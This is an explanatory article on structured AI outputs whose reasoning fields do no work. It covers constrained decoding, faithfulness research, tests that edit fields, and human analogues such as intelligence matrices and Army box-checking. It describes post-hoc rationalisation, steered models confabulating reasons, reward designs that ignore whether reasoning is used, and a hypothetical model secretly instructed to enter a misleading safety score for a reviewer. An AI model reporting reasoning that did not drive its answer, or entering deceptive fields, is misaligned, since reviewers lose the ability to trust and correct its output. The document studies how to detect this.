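# Reasoning fields that do no work: template compliance in structured AI outputs and how to test for it

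## What is a reasoning field, and when does it do no work?

A structured output is text that a language model writes into a fixed set of named fields so that another program can read it directly. Developers use structured outputs to extract data from documents, call software tools and pass work between programs. A schema specifies the fields, their types and their order. Many schemas have fields only for facts, such as a name or a date. Some also have reasoning fields, where the model must state reasons, assumptions or intermediate findings.

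A sample schema in OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* applies the pattern to school algebra. It has a list of steps, each with an explanation and an output, followed by a field for the final answer. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, shows a completed form for 8x + 7 = −23, with five steps and the answer x = −15/4. Anyone can follow the work line by line, which is much of the attraction. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Breaking the Chain* that people who build such forms also expect to be able to steer the outcome by correcting the entries. For example, if a doctor corrects one item in a diagnostic checklist, the diagnosis should reflect the correction.

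A model can fill every reasoning field with sensible content and still not use any of it to reach its answer, with no visible sign of this in the output. Template compliance means filling every required field in the right form, whether or not the content affects the answer.

### The supply-route form

Suppose a relief organisation must send supplies by one of two roads. It gives a model a page of notes on both roads and a form to complete. The form asks for a score from 1 to 5 on time, safety and road condition, where higher is better, and the instructions set the weights at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. After the scores come the weighted totals, a justification and a recommendation. The model returns this, in the common data format JSON:

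```
{
  "route_a": {"time": 4, "safety": 2, "road_condition": 4, "total": 3.0},
  "route_b": {"time": 2, "safety": 4, "road_condition": 3, "total": 3.2},
  "justification": "Route B is slower, but its safety outweighs the delay.",
  "recommendation": "B"
}
```

The arithmetic is right. Route A gets 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 3.0, and Route B gets 2 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 3.2. Route B wins because safety carries half the weight.

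### What the schema guarantees

A language model writes one token (a short word or a piece of a longer one) at a time. At each step, the model takes in the request and everything it has written so far and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Nothing in this loop enforces a form, so the model may write "fairly safe" where the form requires a digit.

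Constrained decoding adds a masking step to the loop. As Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe it in *JSONSchemaBench*, the software tracks the current position in the schema, works out which tokens could validly come next, masks all the others, and then samples. Masking a token means setting its logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. In an example from *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025), only two tokens are valid after the opening brace of a JSON object: a quotation mark to begin a field name, or a closing brace to leave the object empty. The software recomputes the mask at every step, so the text is never invalid, even halfway through.

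Let Z be the total probability that the model gives to the valid tokens. The mask removes the invalid tokens and divides each remaining probability by Z, so the ratios between valid tokens stay the same. Suppose the model has reached Route B's safety score and gives 0.60 to "4", 0.20 to "3" and 0.20 to "high". The mask removes "high", Z is 0.80, and the two digits end up with 0.75 and 0.25. If the model already gives all its probability to valid tokens, Z is 1 and the mask changes nothing. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) derives this result for whole answers by multiplying the Z values for each token.

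In the last field, the recommendation, the schema allows "A" or "B", and the mask permits either letter whatever the scores are. The model's own probabilities determine which letter appears, and they may or may not reflect the scores. The schema ensures that the score fields contain digits and the recommendation field contains a letter, but it doesn't require the recommendation to match the scores.

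OpenAI's service goes further by requiring developers to mark every field as required, so the model returns something for each, though a developer can allow an explicit null. Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, likewise promises required fields of the right type, except in refusals, responses that hit the length limit and cases of stray capital letters. Neither company promises that the content of the fields will be correct. OpenAI warns that the outputs "can still contain mistakes", and *The Constraint Tax* (2026), which deals with small models, calls this failure "wrong answer, valid schema".

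Checking the finished form does not show how the model came to write "B" either. A schema describes the structure of data, and *What is a schema?*, an introduction to JSON Schema, the most widely used schema language, says that it cannot capture some relationships between data elements. It suggests a second round of checks in an ordinary programming language. For the route form, a few lines of code could recompute the totals and check that the recommendation names the higher one. This would measure internal consistency, the agreement between the fields and the answer as the model first wrote them. That is useful, but it still tests only the document. Under the Internet Engineering Task Force's draft standard *JSON Schema* (2026), validation keywords may accept or reject an input based only on the schema and the input itself, which excludes how the model produced it.

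Researchers also disagree on a separate question, whether forms make models more or less accurate. Geng and colleagues reported gains of up to 4% from constrained decoding, even on school mathematics. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found no causal effect of the format on the answers of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in 43 of 48 scenarios. Their forms had one field for reasoning and one for the answer, and they scored only the answer. A form could leave accuracy unchanged whether the model's answers depended entirely on the reasoning fields or not at all.

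### Two forms that look the same

Suppose two models complete the route form from the same notes, and both return exactly the text above. When the first model reaches the recommendation field, it writes "B" because B has the higher total, 3.2 to 3.0. The second model writes "B" because the notes mention that gunmen attacked a convoy on Route A two weeks ago, and it would have done so whatever the scores were.

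Someone can tell the two models apart by editing the form, but not by reading it. They lower Route B's safety score from 4 to 3, correct its total to 2.7, delete the justification and let each model finish the form from that point.

| Form as the model receives it | First model recommends | Second model recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Route B safety 4, totals 3.0 and 3.2 | B | B |
| Route B safety 3, totals 3.0 and 2.7 | A | B |

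Both models initially gave the same advice, which may well have been good, but the difference between them matters to anyone who relies on the form. If a reviewer who knows the roads corrects a score, the first model's recommendation will change but the second's won't. An auditor who approves the second model's scores has approved numbers that didn't affect its recommendation.

### Load-bearing and idle

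The difference is one of cause and effect, and a small diagram captures it.

```
request ─────► fields ─────► answer
   │                            ▲
   └──────── direct path ───────┘
```

When the model writes its answer, it has both the request and the completed fields in its context. The request can therefore affect the answer directly or through the fields. Somov and colleagues describe the same structure, with X for the input, M for the intermediate structure and Y for the decision. They intervene by replacing M with an edited version while keeping X fixed, so any systematic change in Y must have come through M.

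Reasoning is load-bearing if a relevant change in its content changes the answer. It is idle if it is present and plausible but has no effect on the answer. A change is relevant if it should lead to a different answer, and only such a change can show that the reasoning is idle. For example, raising Route B's safety score from 4 to 5 brings its total to 3.7, but a model that follows the scores perfectly will still recommend B.

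The diagram also shows why internal consistency proves little. The scores and the recommendation can agree because one produced the other, or because the same request produced both. Somov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own measure of self-consistency, because a shortcut from the input may happen to agree with the fields.

In many current models, the direct path also includes native reasoning, which is the thinking a reasoning model produces in a separate channel before it starts on the form. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, native reasoning cannot be switched off on several of the newest Claude models, and developers see at most a summary of it. The schema does not apply to native reasoning, so the model can weigh the two routes at length and choose B before it fills in the first field, Route A's time score. The native reasoning may then have caused both the scores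 and the recommendation, and the two will agree closely.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a JSON field for the model's "reasoning" or "thinking" can lead several recent models to refuse the request. A developer can still ask for a short explanation or the evidence behind a result, so the justification field in the route form should be acceptable. That field holds an explanation of the answer, while the model's thinking goes in a separate place outside the form.

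Dependence comes in degrees. A model's output can vary between runs, so suppose it recommends B in 95 of 100 runs with the form as written. If the edit to the safety score lowers that count to 5, the recommendation depends almost entirely on the score. If the count stays at 95, the recommendation doesn't depend on the score, and if it falls to 60, the score is one of several influences. Dependence can also vary between requests. The scores may determine the recommendation when two roads are closely matched but have no effect when one road is plainly deadly.

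Some fields in a form may also affect the recommendation while others don't, a difference that a single verdict on the reasoning as a whole would miss. For example, a model might switch to Route A when Route B's safety score is lowered from 4 to 3. If the safety score is put back to 4 and Route B's road-condition score is lowered from 3 to 1 instead, Route B's total becomes 2.8, below Route A's 3.0, so the model should again switch to A. If it stays with B, the safety score affects its recommendation but the road-condition score does not.

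### Plausible, faithful and post-hoc

Whether reasoning affects an answer is a separate question from whether it truthfully describes how the answer came about. The standard terms for the second question come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is persuasive but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

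Jacovi and Goldberg also concluded that human ratings cannot establish faithfulness, because a person who already understood how the model worked would not need the explanation. If a panel of transport officers praises the justification in the route form, they have measured its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation simplifies, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and it is more useful to ask whether the explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers have not settled how to measure that. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls it an open problem because nobody can directly observe the model's decision process and the available proxies rest on different assumptions.

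A third term, post-hoc reasoning, means reasoning that a model writes after its answer is already settled, even if the reasoning appears first. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies the chain of thought, the step-by-step text that a model writes before an answer, and stresses that coming before the answer does not make this text the cause of the answer. The same is true of the score fields, which come before the recommendation only because the schema lists them in that order.

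Reasoning can be post-hoc, idle or unfaithful without being all three. If the second model had written "a recent attack makes Route A too dangerous" as its justification, that sentence would have been post-hoc and idle, but also an accurate account of why it chose B. Lanham and colleagues allow that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful, though it has more ways of failing to be. Idle reasoning doesn't have to be post-hoc either. A model might score both routes before it has an answer, then decide from the notes at the last field without using its scores.

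### What idle reasoning is not

Reasoning can be wrong and still determine the model's answer. Suppose the notes report that a flood has washed out part of Route B. Its road condition should score 1, but the model writes 3. With the correct score, Route B's total would be 2.8 and the organisation should take Route A, but the model recommends Route B because of the wrong score. The form has worked as its designers intended, though on bad information, and correcting the score would correct the recommendation. Idle scores may be accurate, but correcting a wrong one would not change the recommendation.

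Unfaithful reasoning can also affect the answer. Suppose the notes mention that the depot manager favours Route B. Without that remark, the model would have given Route B a 3 for safety and recommended Route A, but because of it the model writes 4 and recommends B. The score affects the recommendation, since changing it back to 3 restores A. The manager's preference caused the higher score, but it appears nowhere in the form. Editing the scores would show that they affect the recommendation, but not that the manager's preference influenced them.

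Redundant reasoning is easy to mistake for idle reasoning. Suppose the organisation also forbids any route with a safety score below 3, and the justification cites both this rule and the totals. Either reason is enough to select B, because the rule excludes Route A, which scores 2, and the totals favour B. Deleting just one reason leaves the answer unchanged, so each looks idle when tested separately. Only removing both shows that the answer depended on them.

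Deliberate deception involves an aim. Suppose a haulage firm that works Route B supplied the model and gave it hidden instructions to win the firm business. In its native reasoning, the model rates the road's safety at 2, but it enters a 4 so that the reviewer will approve. That score may have no effect on the recommendation, which the instructions had already fixed, but it is meant to mislead the reviewer. Reasoning can be idle without any such aim. The second model in the table was hiding nothing, and its idle scores are not evidence that it was.

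### Three families of test

You can't tell from a finished form whether its reasoning fields affected the answer, so every test has to change the fields and check whether the answer changes. A truncation test cuts the reasoning short or deletes it, for instance by removing all the scores. A perturbation test keeps the reasoning but alters its content, perhaps by putting a mistake into one score. An answer-dependence check edits a field so that it implies a known different answer, then checks whether the model gives that answer. For example, lowering Route B's safety score to 3 implies Route A, so the check is whether the model now recommends Route A.

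## How do human staffs complete templates without using them?

Intelligence agencies and armed forces had people fill in reasoning forms long before language models did. The supply-route form is a small version of the decision matrix, a table in which a military staff scores possible courses of action against weighted criteria before recommending one to the commander. Intelligence analysts use a larger family of templates called structured analytic techniques. In a key assumptions check, for example, they list the assumptions behind a judgement and question each one. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND review by Artner, Girven and Bruce, explains that the techniques are supposed to make an analyst's reasoning visible, which should help to catch biases and let readers see how the analyst reached a conclusion. US agencies adopted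 the techniques more widely after the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons of mass destruction.

A staff can make a choice first and then fill in a decision matrix to support it. Suppose the relief organisation's staff has settled on Route A before opening the form. With the weights in the instructions, Route B wins by 3.2 to 3.0. If the staff swaps the weights for time and safety, Route A wins by 3.4 to 2.8. If it must keep the weights, it can raise Route A's safety score from 2 to 3, which lifts that route's total to 3.5. Either way, the staff fills in every box and does the sums correctly, but the table plays no part in the choice.

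### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The CIA analyst Richards Heuer devised the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the best-studied of the intelligence templates. His chapter on it, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, recommends it for controversial issues, where analysts want an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they arrived at their judgement. A completed ACH matrix can easily show what they considered, but it shows how they arrived at their judgement only if they really used the matrix to reach it.

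Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, set out the eight steps:

1. Identify all the possible hypotheses, making sure that they exclude one another.
2. List the evidence that bears on them.
3. Draw a matrix with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rate each item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, or as not applicable.
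4. Refine the matrix by deleting evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart, and reconsider the hypotheses.
5. Add up the inconsistent ratings for each hypothesis. The one with the lowest score is tentatively the most likely.
6. Check whether the conclusion would change if a few critical items were wrong or open to another reading.
7. Report the conclusions.
8. Name future events that would support or undermine them.

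Suppose the relief organisation wants to know whether robbers or a political armed group attacked the convoy on Route A. A small matrix might look like this, with C for consistent, I for inconsistent and II for highly inconsistent.

| Evidence | Robbers | Armed group |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers left the cargo behind | II | C |
| Nobody has claimed the attack | C | I |
| The attack took place in daylight | C | C |
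| Inconsistency score | 2 | 1 |

The daylight row fits both hypotheses equally, so analysts delete it in step 4. An I scores one point and a II scores two, which makes the armed group the more likely culprit. Analysts can also adjust for credibility, so that an I scores 1.4 points if the evidence is highly credible and 0.7 if it isn't very credible. Cs score zero because the technique is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a hypothesis one already favours.

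Dhami and colleagues object that the rule ignores supporting evidence and gives no guidance on how to account for how common each explanation was to begin with. If nine in ten attacks on that road are robberies, the analyst has nowhere to enter that fact. An analyst who overrides the matrix may therefore have a good reason.

### Would the analyst have reached the same conclusion anyway?

In 2014, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers, analysts and specialists in analytic methods, and found that none of the interviewees' agencies routinely measured how often analysts used structured techniques or how the techniques affected the quality of analysis. The agencies evaluated samples of finished reports, but did not examine the techniques as part of those evaluations. Many analysts considered the techniques too time-consuming, especially for work with short deadlines. Artner and colleagues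 warned that the techniques were unlikely to help if they became "mechanical processes or box-checking exercises".

They also explained why an outside reviewer would struggle to measure the technique's benefit. The reviewer has to judge whether the report is better than what the analyst would have written without the technique, and in some cases the analyst might have reached the same conclusions anyway. This is again the question of whether the answer depends on the form. An agency normally has one report on one question, by an analyst who either used the technique or didn't, so it can't find out what the same person would have concluded from the same evidence without the matrix.

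An experiment can partly test whether a method affects people's work by randomly assigning them to use it or not and comparing the groups. Dhami and colleagues did this with 50 analysts at a UK intelligence organisation. Twenty-five learned ACH in a half-day session and were told to use it. The other 25 worked however they liked and had their training afterwards.

The task concerned a captured man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. Analysts received 12 facts about him, such as whether he had a job and which languages he spoke, along with the percentage of each tribe's members who fit each fact. They also learned that the tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45% of the population. These figures meant the task had a correct answer. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, gives the Conda tribe a 46% chance and the next most likely tribe 31%, assuming the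 facts are independent.

All 25 trained analysts drew the matrix and rated the evidence, and their written notes show what they did next. Some totals for the untrained group are below 25 because some people's working was too unclear to assess.

| | Trained in ACH | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Counted only inconsistent evidence, as step 5 requires | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
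| Checked whether the conclusion was sensitive to assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a final conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The training clearly changed how the analysts worked. Trained analysts were far more likely than untrained ones to test their conclusions, and 20 of them considered, at least to some extent, how well each fact separated the tribes, compared with 8 in the untrained group. But only 36% of the trained analysts chose the correct tribe, compared with 33% of the untrained analysts and the 25% expected from guessing. The groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the results show no sign of a large one.

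The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) report in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* that the ACH group's probabilities were less coherent than the control group's and marginally less accurate. Coherent probabilities obey the rules of arithmetic. For example, the probabilities for the four tribes should sum to 100%, because the tribes were mutually exclusive and covered every possibility. This is a second analysis of the same experiment on the same 50 people, so it adds little independent support.

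### Skipped steps and idle steps

The poor results could mean that the technique doesn't work, or that hardly anyone used it. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts broke the counting rule in step 5, and 19 of those added up consistent and inconsistent evidence together. Ten didn't do the sensitivity check. Dhami and colleagues also mention earlier research in which army intelligence officers resisted ACH after training and repeated instruction. Even a UK Ministry of Defence handbook departs from the method. It tells analysts to score how likely the evidence would be under each hypothesis and add up the scores, and an analyst who follows it would still believe they were using ACH. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) also concluded that its participants seemed not to have applied the method properly.

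A supervisor can often spot a skipped or altered step from the trace it leaves, such as a missing sensitivity check or a total that includes the wrong ratings. An idle step leaves no such trace, because the analyst has done the work and entered a sensible result.

The nine trained analysts whose conclusions didn't match their own revised matrices come closest to completing a template without using it. The matrix can't have determined their conclusions, though it may have influenced them. The 16 whose conclusions did match are harder to interpret, because an analyst who favoured the Conda tribe from the start could have rated the evidence to fit that view.

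Karvetski and Mandel's own experiment gave participants much less opportunity to skip steps. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online, not chosen for experience as analysts, and asked them to judge whether graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. Each of six cases had a background check and two informants of varying reliability. Participants in the ACH group were asked for every rating and total before giving probabilities, while the control group went straight to the probabilities.

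The technique still brought no advantage. In both groups, the probabilities participants gave the two possibilities added up to more than 100% on average, and their final choices agreed with those probabilities about 74% of the time. Skipped steps therefore can't fully explain ACH's weak results, at least among novices.

A lack of improvement also doesn't prove that the matrix had no effect, since it might have improved some people's answers and worsened others. Karvetski and Mandel built the six cases in mirror-image pairs, with the labels "gang member" and "street artist" swapped, so a perfectly reliable judge would swap the two probabilities as well. On a scale from 0 to 1, ACH users missed this by 0.22 on average and the control group by 0.18. The difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the difference is real, the matrix made people's answers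 less reliable.

They also describe an earlier experiment that came closer to a direct test, in which mock analysts gave probabilities before and after using ACH. Their judgements, pooled across people, were less accurate afterwards, so the form seems to have had an effect here too, and a harmful one.

### The evidence in favour

Some experiments support structured techniques. Artner and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved military analysts' accuracy in one of two controlled experiments but had little effect in the other. They also cite a 2004 experiment in which ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people without a professional intelligence background. Dhami and colleagues, discussing what appears to be the same work, say this was partly because the professionals showed less bias to begin with. In Dhami and colleagues' own experiment,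 23 of the 25 trained analysts identified all 12 relevant facts, compared with 17 of the untrained analysts.

RAND's own evidence comes from a pilot review of finished intelligence reports. Across three small samples, 18 of 63 reports showed signs of a structured technique. Artner and colleagues judged that these covered a broader range of possible outcomes than the others, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. Reading about several outcomes leaves a policymaker better prepared if the main forecast fails.

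It is also partly built into the comparison, because many of the 18 documents used alternative scenarios, and a report with several scenarios naturally covers more outcomes than one without. The reviewers didn't assign techniques at random, and they stressed that their samples were too small for general conclusions. A set of scenarios may also be useful to readers without changing the main judgement. This may have been true of one document, whose authors had only low to moderate confidence in their key judgement but included a short box of alternatives that didn't directly contradict it.

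### When nobody can complete every requirement

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes an organisation where people, unlike analysts in an experiment, don't have time to do the task. Wong and Gerras were both retired US Army officers working at the Army War College. They cite a 2002 count which found that company commanders had to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. They also cite a 2012 inspection of how units were coping with the requirements of the Army's deployment cycle. It found that companies couldn't complete all the mandatory training and administrative tasks at any of the 16 locations inspected.

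Units still had to report on these requirements, and Wong and Gerras argue that admitting non-compliance was seldom a real option. One officer told them that a commander who truthfully reported 85% would look like a failure beside all the others who had somehow managed 100%. A captain described squads of nine in which the "smartest dude" took an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another said he was "just filling a box on a slide" when he reported for months that 90% of his vehicles were ready, while knowing that they would break down if anyone moved them.

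Storyboards, the slides on which junior leaders in Iraq and Afghanistan had to describe each incident, are the reports that come closest to a reasoning field. One captain said that after a couple of months he saved his old storyboards and cut and pasted from them when something similar happened. The result looked like an account of the event but gave headquarters a poor picture of it. Officers took more care when they could see the point of a report. One said that requests to evacuate casualties were timely and accurate because everyone knew what they were for.

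Wong and Gerras base their account on discussions with scores of officers and some civilians, at several Army posts and in the Pentagon. They didn't draw a representative sample or count false reports, so they can't show how common the practice is, despite their sweeping claim that officers routinely lie. Most of their examples are also false records, such as a certificate for a course that a soldier never took. Idle reasoning is different because an idle matrix may contain nothing untrue.

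### How far the comparison with models goes

Checks on people and models share a weakness. Neither a certificate sent to headquarters nor a form validated by software shows whether the content was of any use to whoever filled it in. The ACH experiments also show that a template can visibly change the working without improving the answer, so a fuller or tidier form is poor evidence of a better decision. Only tests on models can establish how often models behave this way.

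Such tests are much easier to run on models, because a model rerun on an edited form has no memory of its earlier attempt. If a staff recommends Route B and is then asked to reconsider with B's safety score lowered to 3, its members will remember their first answer and may guess the purpose of the exercise. An experimenter can instead give different versions of the form to different staffs, but that measures an average effect across groups and is weak evidence of why one particular staff chose B.

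The causes also differ. Wong and Gerras's officers had more work than time and good reason to fear the consequences of reporting honestly. A model filling in the route form can complete every field in seconds and has no promotion at stake. Wong and Gerras's main remedy, cutting the number of requirements, addresses a shortage of time, so there is little reason to expect it to work on a model. An explanation of idle fields in model outputs has to start with how developers train models and how models generate text.

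## Why would a model fill in a required field without using it?

When a schema marks a field as required, constrained decoding blocks the closing brace until the field has a value, so the model has to write something there. That text may still have no effect on the answer, for any of five reasons. Experiments show that models often lean towards an answer before they write any reasoning, and that some software has made them write the answer first. Reasoning models certainly think before they start filling in the fields, though it isn't clear how often this keeps the fields from affecting the answer. The other two explanations, that training doesn't require models to use the fields and that stronger models can manage without them, rest mostly on inference.

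### The model may already have an answer

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked inside five small language models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families for their answers before the models had written any reasoning. None was a reasoning model. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no question: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the model then wrote its reasoning, followed by its answer.

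As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Cox and colleagues recorded these at the colon that ended the prompt, the last token before the reasoning. For each task they took 500 training questions and sorted them by the answer the model eventually gave. They then averaged the activations for each answer and subtracted one average from the other:

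w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

The result, w, is a direction that points from "no" towards "yes", and the method is called a difference-of-means probe. For 500 new questions, they calculated how closely the activations pointed along w and checked how well that score predicted the model's eventual answer. They measured this with the AUC, which is the chance that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

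The table shows the range across the five models, using each model's best layer, and the average change in accuracy when the models wrote out their reasoning instead of answering immediately.

| Task | AUC before any reasoning | Average gain from written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 1.2 points |
| Social acceptability | 0.993 to 0.998 | −0.2 points |
| Sports plausibility | 0.808 to 0.961 | 9.4 points |
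| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 9.7 points |

Probes of the models' activations predicted the answer almost perfectly on questions that don't take several steps, such as whether anyone carried an iPhone at Iwo Jima. They did much worse on the logic questions, which require the model to put about three objects in order, and Cox and colleagues infer that the models worked out those answers while writing. However, the probes didn't consistently do worse where reasoning helped more. Reasoning helped nearly as much on sports questions as on logic, yet the probes predicted the sports answers far better. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning on the logic task, more than any other model, and also had the highest AUC there.

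Predicting a model's answer from its activations doesn't prove that the answer is already fixed. Suppose a model has processed the notes on the two supply routes, including the attack on Route A. Its activations might reflect the attack, which would let a probe predict "B" even if the model went on to score both routes and base its answer on the scores.

Cox and colleagues therefore used steering, which means changing a model's activations, to see whether the answers changed too. For questions that a model had answered correctly, they added a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt to push the model towards the wrong answer. For comparison, they also pushed the activations by the same amount in random directions at right angles to w.

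Pushing along w flipped more answers than pushing in a random direction in every model and task. Random pushes also flipped some answers, because a strong enough push in any direction damages the model until it guesses, and guessing flips about half the answers to a yes-or-no question. The gap was widest in the two largest models, which the random pushes disrupted less.

The steered models also wrote reasons for their wrong answers. One stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and so accepted an implausible sentence about him. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. Cox and colleagues call an invented premise confabulation, and a conclusion that doesn't follow from true premises non-entailment.

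In a sample of 200 steered answers, an AI judge found 108 with both a false premise and a conclusion that didn't follow, more than the 47 confabulations and 40 cases of non-entailment combined. This mixed pattern became more frequent as the steering grew stronger, so some of it probably reflects damage to the model. When the judge classified the sample again, it gave the same label only 81.5% of the time.

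Either pattern could occur in the route form. A model that favours Route B from the start might give it a 4 for safety when the notes justify only a 3. Or it might enter the 3, which puts Route A ahead by 3.0 to 2.7, and still recommend B. A program that compares the totals with the recommendation would catch the second error but not the first.

The steering evidence has two limits. First, the pushes continued while the model wrote its answer, so they may have acted partly on the final word and not on an earlier decision, a possibility Cox and colleagues leave open. Second, steering had little success on the one reasoning model they tried, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and even there steering changed hardly any more answers than random pushes did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models work out more of the answer in their written reasoning.

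The experiment shows that small models without native reasoning often have an answer available before they start to explain it. It used free text rather than JSON fields, but a JSON field follows the same kind of prompt, and nothing about the format would prevent the model from leaning towards an answer before it fills in the field.

### The answer field may come first

A model writes each token from the text before it, so reasoning that comes after the answer field can't have affected the answer, however sensible it looks. The order of the fields is enough to establish this without an experiment.

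Few developers who want a model to reason would put the answer field before the reasoning field, but some software has reordered the fields automatically. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (2024), the developer Dylan Castillo describes a schema with a field called "reasoning" followed by one called "answer". Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash did unexpectedly badly with it. Castillo found that the interface was sorting the fields alphabetically, which put "answer" first, and confirmed that it did the same to all 100 random schemas in a test.

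The same sorting would rearrange the route form like this:

```
{
  "justification": "Route B is slower, but its safety outweighs the delay.",
  "recommendation": "B",
  "route_a": {"road_condition": 4, "safety": 2, "time": 4, "total": 3.0},
  "route_b": {"road_condition": 3, "safety": 4, "time": 2, "total": 3.2}
}
```

A program that looks up fields by name would treat this exactly like the original. But the model recommended B before writing any scores, so none of the eight numbers could have affected the recommendation.

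Castillo renamed the "answer" field "solution" so that it would come after "reasoning" alphabetically. Accuracy on school maths problems was then 93%. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had reported 48% for the same model and setting. Castillo had also improved the prompts, so field order may not explain the whole difference. On a puzzle about shuffled objects, the model still scored 11 points lower with the schema than with free text.

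Other developers ran into the same problem. In *Output order in structured outputs*, a post on Google's developer forum, one of them found that Gemini filled in an image's categories before its reasoning. Renaming "reasoning" to "explanation" reversed the order. The answer can also come first for reasons other than sorting. Tam and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to join the last letters of several words, using OpenAI's JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but doesn't enforce a particular schema. Every response put the answer before the reason.

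Current interfaces are better at preserving field order. Another forum post, *Does Gemini OpenAI-Compatible Mode Structured Outputs Preserve Key Ordering?*, quotes OpenAI's documentation as saying that outputs will keep the schema's order, while Gemini's documentation at the time said that fields could be sorted alphabetically. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* says the interface now preserves the developer's order on all Gemini 2.5 models. gemini-ex's *Structured Outputs Guide*, the manual for a programming library, dates the update to November 2025. No interface will correct the order if a developer puts the answer first by mistake.

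Castillo also directly measured the effect of putting the answer before the reasoning, in *Structured outputs: don't put the cart before the horse* (2024). GPT-4o answered a set of reasoning questions three times with each of two schemas, which differed only in the order of their two fields. It got 46.67% right with the reasoning first and 33.33% with the answer first. The test was small and used an older model, and the margins of error are about 11 points either way, but the difference was statistically significant when the results were compared question by question. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt that set out a structured way of reasoning similarly lost its benefit when other instructions made the model state its conclusion first.

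A model can also give its answer early, in a field labeled as something else. In the original route form, the justification comes before the recommendation, but the model already writes there that Route B's safety outweighs the delay. The justification therefore partly states the choice, which leaves the model little to decide in the recommendation field. The scores can still influence the choice because they come before both fields.

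### Reasoning models think before they reach the form

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that modern reasoning models write a chain of thought before they produce an answer. With structured output, the answer is the whole form, including its reasoning field. A model that has already chosen B in its chain of thought therefore fills in the form as a record of that decision.

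If the model reasons before filling in the form, that reasoning may be essential to its choice even though the form's fields go unused. Suppose the model gave Route B a 4 for safety while it was thinking and would have chosen Route A if it had given B a 3. The score determined the choice, but the 4 on the form is a copy. If a reviewer changes the copy to a 3, the original 4 is still in the model's context, which complicates any test that edits only the form.

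These models do their thinking before they fill in the form, but it is only an inference that this leaves the fields unused. A model may think briefly and work out the details in the form, or filling in a score may expose an error in its earlier choice.

### Training doesn't require the model to use the field

Developers train many models partly by reinforcement learning. The model produces many outputs, a program or another model gives them points, and training makes the outputs with more points more likely. Suppose a developer trains a model on route forms, giving 1 point for the right recommendation and 0.2 for valid JSON with every field complete. A model that uses the scores it enters in the form and one that bases its recommendation only on the convoy attack can return the same text. If the form is valid and complete and the recommendation is right, both would earn 1.2. Adding points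 for a plausible justification would still leave their totals equal, because their justifications are identical.

Rewards for choosing the right route can indirectly encourage a model to use the score fields. Training will strengthen the habit of working through the scores if doing so leads to the right route more often, but not if the model already chooses correctly without them.

Cox and colleagues suggest that rewards can even favour ignoring the reasoning. They imagine a capable model given an easy question along with working that contains a mistake. The model can follow the mistake to a wrong answer, or ignore it and give the answer it knows to be right. Most developers would prefer the right answer, even though the written working then has no effect on it. Cox and colleagues also argue that when computing power is limited, a model that is already confident gains little from deriving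 the answer again. It may do better to write less and discount any step that contradicts its first answer.

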